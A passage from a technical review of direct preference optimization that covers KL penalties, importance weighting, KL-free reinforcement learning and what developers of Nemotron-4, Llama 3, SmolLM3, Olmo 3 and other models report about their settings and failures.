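$$-\log\sigma(\beta m)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta m}{2}+\frac{\beta^2m^2}{8}$$

The linear term rewards the policy for separating the two answers in a pair, and the squared term limits that separation. When both answers are sampled from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so DPO already includes an approximate KL penalty. On old pairs, this proportionality stops holding as the policy moves away from the distribution that produced them.

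In Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the effect of the squared term has two parts. Together, they push down an answer whose log-ratio is above the average for the reference's answers and push up one that is below it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the term then pushes down both answers, but that accounts for only one of the parts. The term evens out the log-ratios of answers in the data but doesn't stop them from all shifting together, so probability can still move entirely to answers outside the data.

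Their remedy is importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. They multiply the loss on each pair by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;\varepsilon\right)$$

so that pairs the policy would still write count for more. The cap ε prevents a few pairs from dominating. (The printed formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the text describes a cap.)

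In practice the weight mostly reduces a pair's influence to almost nothing. If the chosen answer gains 1 nat and the rejected one loses 10, the weight is $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001. If both lose 5 nats, it is even smaller. Ordinary DPO at β = 0.01, by contrast, continues to train on a pair until the relative margin reaches hundreds of nats. Importance weighting only stops the pairs from pushing the policy further. It can't reverse drift that has already happened, because the data doesn't contain the text the policy has drifted toward.

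This was enough in the summarisation task. At β = 0.01, the policy stopped drifting at a divergence of about 30 nats, and its quality did not decline over two passes. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. The average ratio of policy to reference probability fell throughout training, so fewer and fewer pairs had any influence. At β = 0.1, the weighted policy scored better than the other methods even though it moved further from the reference, so less divergence can't explain the gain.

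The chat runs used one pass and β = 0.05. The first column gives each method's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers on Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Anthropic dialogue | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a text term | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| Chi-squared preference optimization | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
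| DPO with importance weighting | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

At this ordinary β, GPT-4 rated dialogue worse with three of the four constraints. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 are mostly about as large as the sampling error. The constraints seem to help most when β is so low that plain DPO over-optimises, which a developer could also avoid by raising β.

### Training without a KL penalty

Since 2025, some reinforcement learning recipes for reasoning have omitted the KL penalty and still produced coherent models. The best-known example is DAPO, published that year. These results suggest that a policy can remain readable without an explicit penalty for moving away from a reference model.

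In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues argue that sampling itself keeps the policy close to the starting model. Suppose, for example, that a model solves a problem in 25% of its attempts, and each update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. The policy ends up writing only correct answers, in the same proportions as before. Its KL divergence from the starting model is $-\ln 0.25$, or 1.39 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. Supervised training on someone else's correct solution could move the policy much further. If the starting model gave that solution a probability of $e^{-40}$, a policy that always writes it has a divergence of 40 nats.

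Real updates also change answers that nobody sampled, but automatic checks catch nonsense once the policy starts to write it.

DAPO dropped the KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Its result therefore doesn't show that the policy stayed close. It is better evidence that a policy can move far and remain coherent, provided that training keeps scoring the policy's own outputs.

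Contrastive losses also work well on fresh samples. Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on sampled answers that they checked automatically. As one baseline, they ran DPO on the best and worst of eight samples per prompt and compared it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | APPS (programming) |
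|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.9% | 32.8% | 44.2% |
| DPO | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| GRPO | 85.6% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| GraphDPO without reference solutions | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

The starting score on MATH-500 is surprisingly low for a model specialised in reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from learning the expected format or finishing within a length limit. Even so, DPO on sampled answers roughly matched GRPO. GraphDPO did better than both with a KL coefficient that decayed to zero. However, its loss still contains the reference, which by Nguyen and colleagues' approximation adds a separate KL penalty on fresh samples. These runs therefore can't show that sampling is enough without a reference.

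Sampling does not entirely prevent over-optimisation. In a 2024 comparison by Tang and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, both online and offline training eventually lost quality as divergence grew, but online training lost less and achieved higher quality at the same divergence. The policy can still find text that a learned reward model or judge overrates. Checks on numerical answers or computer programs are harder to exploit.

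Hybrid preference optimization doesn't label the samples it draws from the current policy, so they affect training only through the KL penalty. In DAPO the reward evaluates the samples, so the penalty is less necessary. Both methods use text from the current policy, unlike ordinary DPO. Chi-squared preference optimization and importance weighting don't use such text either, yet both limited over-optimisation on summaries. Stopping in time can therefore keep divergence low without any new text, at least when the test prompts resemble the training prompts.

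A cleaner experiment would compare fixed and freshly sampled pairs, each with and without a KL penalty, at the same learning rate and β. It would include a constant reference in the contrast, because fresh pairs would then lose the built-in pull towards fluent text. If policies trained on fresh pairs with that reference remained readable without a penalty, the labels on the fresh samples would be keeping them readable. Prompts unlike the training data would test these policies harder, because neither the labels nor a penalty sampled on the training prompts would directly constrain the output there.

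## What developers report from training released models

Developers of released models seldom run controlled experiments on their preference training, but some describe what went wrong and what they changed in response. Two of the fullest accounts, both from 2024, cover NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and Meta's Llama 3.

### Nemotron-4: both answers became less probable

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B with SFT, then DPO, then three rounds of its own method. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that during DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell steadily while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen answers were good. Long runs overfitted, and a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another.

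*Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024), which introduced the Eurus family of reasoning models, reports a similar fall. DPO pushed the implicit reward of chosen answers below zero, meaning that these answers became less probable than under the reference model. With two other preference losses, KTO and NCA, this reward kept rising, and models performed better when the training method preserved it better. A ranking of three methods is weak evidence that preserving the reward improves performance, and in Yan and colleagues' 33B runs the best result came from the only scenario in which chosen answers lost probability.

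NVIDIA added a likelihood term on the chosen answers to keep the policy from moving far from the preference data, especially because the reference model had not generated those data. Where no correct answer was available to check against, NVIDIA used a reward model to select pairs with good chosen answers, so that the policy would not learn to imitate poor ones.

They tuned β between 0.0003 and 0.003. At β = 0.001, replacing a reference margin of 100 nats with zero changes a pair's weight by only about 0.025, and the weight falls to 0.05 only at a relative margin of 2,900 nats. The reference therefore had little influence on the updates, and the weights rarely became small enough to stop them. The text term, a learning rate of at most $3\times10^{-7}$ and a run of about 625 updates probably did more than the reference to keep the model coherent.

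The DPO stage did little visible harm in this form, but it also brought little benefit. The score on MT-Bench went from 7.99 to 7.90, and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 61.4% to 61.7%. The large gains came from the next stage, Reward-aware Preference Optimization. Its loss replaces the one-sided label with a reward model's estimate of how much better the chosen answer is, and it reaches its minimum when

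$$\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})=\Delta r$$

where $\Delta r$ is the estimated difference in reward. Unlike DPO with one label per pair, this loss has a finite optimum. For a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.01, the policy margin should end 100 nats above the reference margin. Each of the three rounds took the previous checkpoint as its reference, so the same pair could move the margin by up to 300 nats in total.

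After these rounds, IFEval was 79.9% and MT-Bench was 8.22. NVIDIA had also switched to a larger, more loosely filtered set of 300,000 pairs and changed the weight of the text term, so the gain can't be attributed to the finite optimum alone.

### Llama 3: answers that repeated themselves or stopped too soon

Meta ran six rounds of SFT and DPO on Llama 3, with β = 0.1. Chat models use special tokens to mark where a message begins and ends. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that including these tokens in the DPO loss could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. The developers removed the tokens from the loss for both the chosen and the rejected answer. They hypothesize that because the tokens appear in both, the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time.

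A simple calculation suggests how one loss could cause both of these opposite symptoms. The end marker follows different text in the two answers, so its updates don't cancel exactly. For a token with probability $p$, the push on its logit is proportional to $1-p$. If the model would end the chosen answer with probability 95% and the rejected one with probability 60%, the upward push is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.40. If the network treats the two endings as similar, the model then becomes less likely to stop. If instead the chosen answer stops where the model would have continued, the imbalance reverses and the model learns to stop early. Meta published no measurements that would test this, but in Liu and colleagues' runs, too, the end-of-text token lost the most probability of all common tokens.

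Llama 3's training also used a text-likelihood term, with a weight of 0.2. Meta adapted it from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), in which the log-probability of chosen answers fell without the term and rose with it. The developers don't say whether Llama 3's term sums or averages over tokens, which greatly affects its strength. At β = 0.1, a new pair pushes on each answer's log-probability with a strength of 0.05. A summed text term would be four times as strong, while an averaged one would be about 1% as strong for an answer of 284 tokens, the average in Meta's preference data.

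The learning rate may have contributed to the problem. Meta used $10^{-5}$ for DPO, which is the same rate it used for supervised fine-tuning of its largest models and over thirty times NVIDIA's maximum.

### SmolLM3: a sweep of β with the opposite reading

Hugging Face trained the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 with Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a variant of DPO. *SmolLM3* (2025) describes the reference as the model at the start of training. For the preference pairs with written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B generated the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. The pairs without reasoning came from an existing dataset, Tulu 3.

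The version of APO in SmolLM3, called APO-zero, scores each answer against the reference separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APO\text{-}zero}}=\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_l)\big)-\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)\big)$$

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 nats and lowered the rejected one's by 10. The loss is then −0.46. If both log-probabilities fall by another 100 nats, this loss rises almost to zero, while DPO's does not change. The reference therefore constrains the level of the two probabilities as well as their ratio.

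Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports a sweep of β from 0.01 to 0.99. The best value was 0.1, and lower values produced a model worse than the one before preference training. In DPO, including the standard trainer that Hugging Face used, a lower β lets the policy move further from the reference, so the sweep suggests that moving too far harms the model. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that quality collapses once β is too small. The playbook instead describes low β as keeping the policy close to the reference, and concludes that fitting the preferences matters more than staying close.

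Learning rates up to about a tenth of the SFT rate improved the model, while higher ones harmed its extended reasoning. The developers also varied the number of pairs from 2,000 to 340,000. Results were mostly stable, but extended reasoning got somewhat worse above 100,000 pairs.

SmolLM3 also lost some of its ability to handle long documents. Hugging Face traced this mainly to an earlier training stage, but also cited the 24,000-token limit on the length of preference examples. The case is therefore weak evidence about preference training.

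### Olmo 3 and high-contrast pairs

To train its open model family Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI combined pairs of answers from the large and the small Qwen3 model with pairs that a GPT model had judged. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a strong contrast between the two answers was critical for improvement. This seems to conflict with the argument that crude contrasts teach the habits of whichever model wrote the better answers. Both can be true if developers want to copy most of the large model's habits, such as careful reasoning.

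The developers did not want the model to learn to favor longer answers. Before filtering, the two answers differed by at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs and by at least 564 in a fifth of the Qwen pairs. Controlling for length made the trained model's answers much shorter and lowered its benchmark scores after DPO. But reinforcement learning then progressed more reliably from this model and led to a better final model than starting from the one that scored higher after DPO.

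Other researchers have described the settings for the previous generation, OLMo 2. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the OLMo setting as DPO with length normalisation and the initial policy as reference, and uses β = 5 for the 7-billion-parameter model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses the same β and says that it took its settings from the developers' papers. But it also lists β = 5 for SmolLM3, for which Hugging Face's own sweep favoured 0.1, so second-hand values may be unreliable. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) states that the preference pairs for the smallest OLMo 2 model came from many models and that a language model ranked the answers.

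One outside experiment, in *GroupDPO* (2026), trained an Olmo 3 checkpoint with a DPO variant that used eight answers per prompt and no text term. The model averaged 38.2% across six mathematics tests after 200 steps and scored zero on every test after 1,139. With the text term and the same β, it still averaged 46.5% after 1,139 steps.

### Two recipes from late 2026

LLM-jp-4, a Japanese and English model family, comes closest to the original DPO recipe. For each prompt, its developers sampled four answers from the fine-tuned model, which was also the reference, and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score them (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). They kept the best and worst answers if the scores differed enough, and discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

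Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) took the other approach in *Limite 1B*, which describes a small model for mathematics. They started from a model they had trained to imitate a 3-billion-parameter teacher, used a copy of it as the reference, and took their pairs from the two Qwen3 models. They averaged log-ratios over tokens so that the loss would not favour longer or shorter answers.

The table sets out current practice. A dash does not mean that the developers kept a setting secret.

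| Model | Reference | β | Length-normalised | Source of the pairs | Problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (settings from other researchers) | starting model | 5 | yes | many models, ranked by a language model (1B version) | – |
| Olmo 3 | – | – | – | Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B; GPT-judged pairs | length bias in unfiltered pairs |
| SmolLM3 | starting model | 0.1 | – | Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B; Tulu 3 | worse than before training at low β; weaker on long documents, mainly from an earlier stage |
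| LLM-jp-4 | starting model | 0.5 | no | the model itself | none |
| Limite 1B | starting model | 5 | yes | Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B | none in the DPO stage |

Length normalisation makes the β values in the table hard to compare. For two reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each, β = 5 with normalisation is as strong as β = 0.0005 without it. At this length, a pair's weight falls to 0.05 at a relative margin of 5.9 nats in LLM-jp-4 and 5,900 nats in Limite 1B. Pairs soon lose their influence in LLM-jp-4, so it could train for about 1,200 updates. In Limite 1B, the loss itself barely limits how far the margin grows, but the run ended after 140 updates.

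### Pairs from elsewhere, and what keeps the policy close

Every reference named in the table is a copy of the starting model, as in the original recipe, but only LLM-jp-4 also follows the recipe in using that model to write the pairs. Llama 3 was an intermediate case because Meta collected new pairs in every round from its best recent models. The answers therefore resembled the policy's own, even though two different models wrote each pair.

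The DPO paper advises first fitting the reference model to the chosen answers when the source of the preference pairs is unknown. SmolLM3's developers did something similar, perhaps without intending it. They had used Qwen3-32B to write part of the supervised fine-tuning data, so the reference model had already been trained on text from the model that wrote the chosen answers. It had not been trained on text from Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers.

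Otherwise, the policy stays close to its starting point mainly because learning rates are low and training is short. The recent recipes use learning rates between $9\times10^{-7}$ and $3\times10^{-6}$, where known, and make one or two passes over the data. Some developers also average model weights. Meta averaged models from different runs at each stage. To restore SmolLM3's performance on long documents, Hugging Face averaged several checkpoints from preference training, then mixed the result (90%) with an earlier checkpoint (10%). Such averaging moves all the weights part of the way back, so it can affect the model's behavior on text that no preference pair or sampled penalty covers.

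Reinforcement learning can later correct a model trained with DPO. After DPO, Limite 1B received 461 reinforcement learning updates, which rewarded correct final answers in its own attempts at mathematics problems only. Prignano and colleagues warn that outside mathematics the model may misread a request or replace it with a loosely related mathematical task. This is an off-distribution failure, but DPO may not have caused it, because nearly all of the model's training was mathematical.

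### Missing comparisons

None of these developers published two runs that differ only in the reference. Hugging Face's sweeps are the most systematic evidence, but every run kept the same reference. Meta introduced masking and a text term together and gave no scores for either alone, so we can't tell which of them stopped the repetition, or whether a lower learning rate would have been enough.

A report without failures is also hard to interpret. Developers have little reason to describe abandoned runs, and later training can hide damage. Readers can learn almost nothing about Limite 1B's short DPO stage from its final scores. LLM-jp-4 had no reinforcement learning after DPO, but its evaluation compares the finished models with other developers' models, not with its own checkpoints from before DPO. It may have no reported failures because self-generated pairs and a high β work well, or because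 nobody looked for subtle damage.

These accounts all describe models with openly available weights, and the recent ones cover models with at most 32 billion parameters. Companies with closed models publish long safety evaluations but say little about their preference losses, references or values of β. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the most capable current systems use offline contrastive training, or whether it has failed for them in the same ways.
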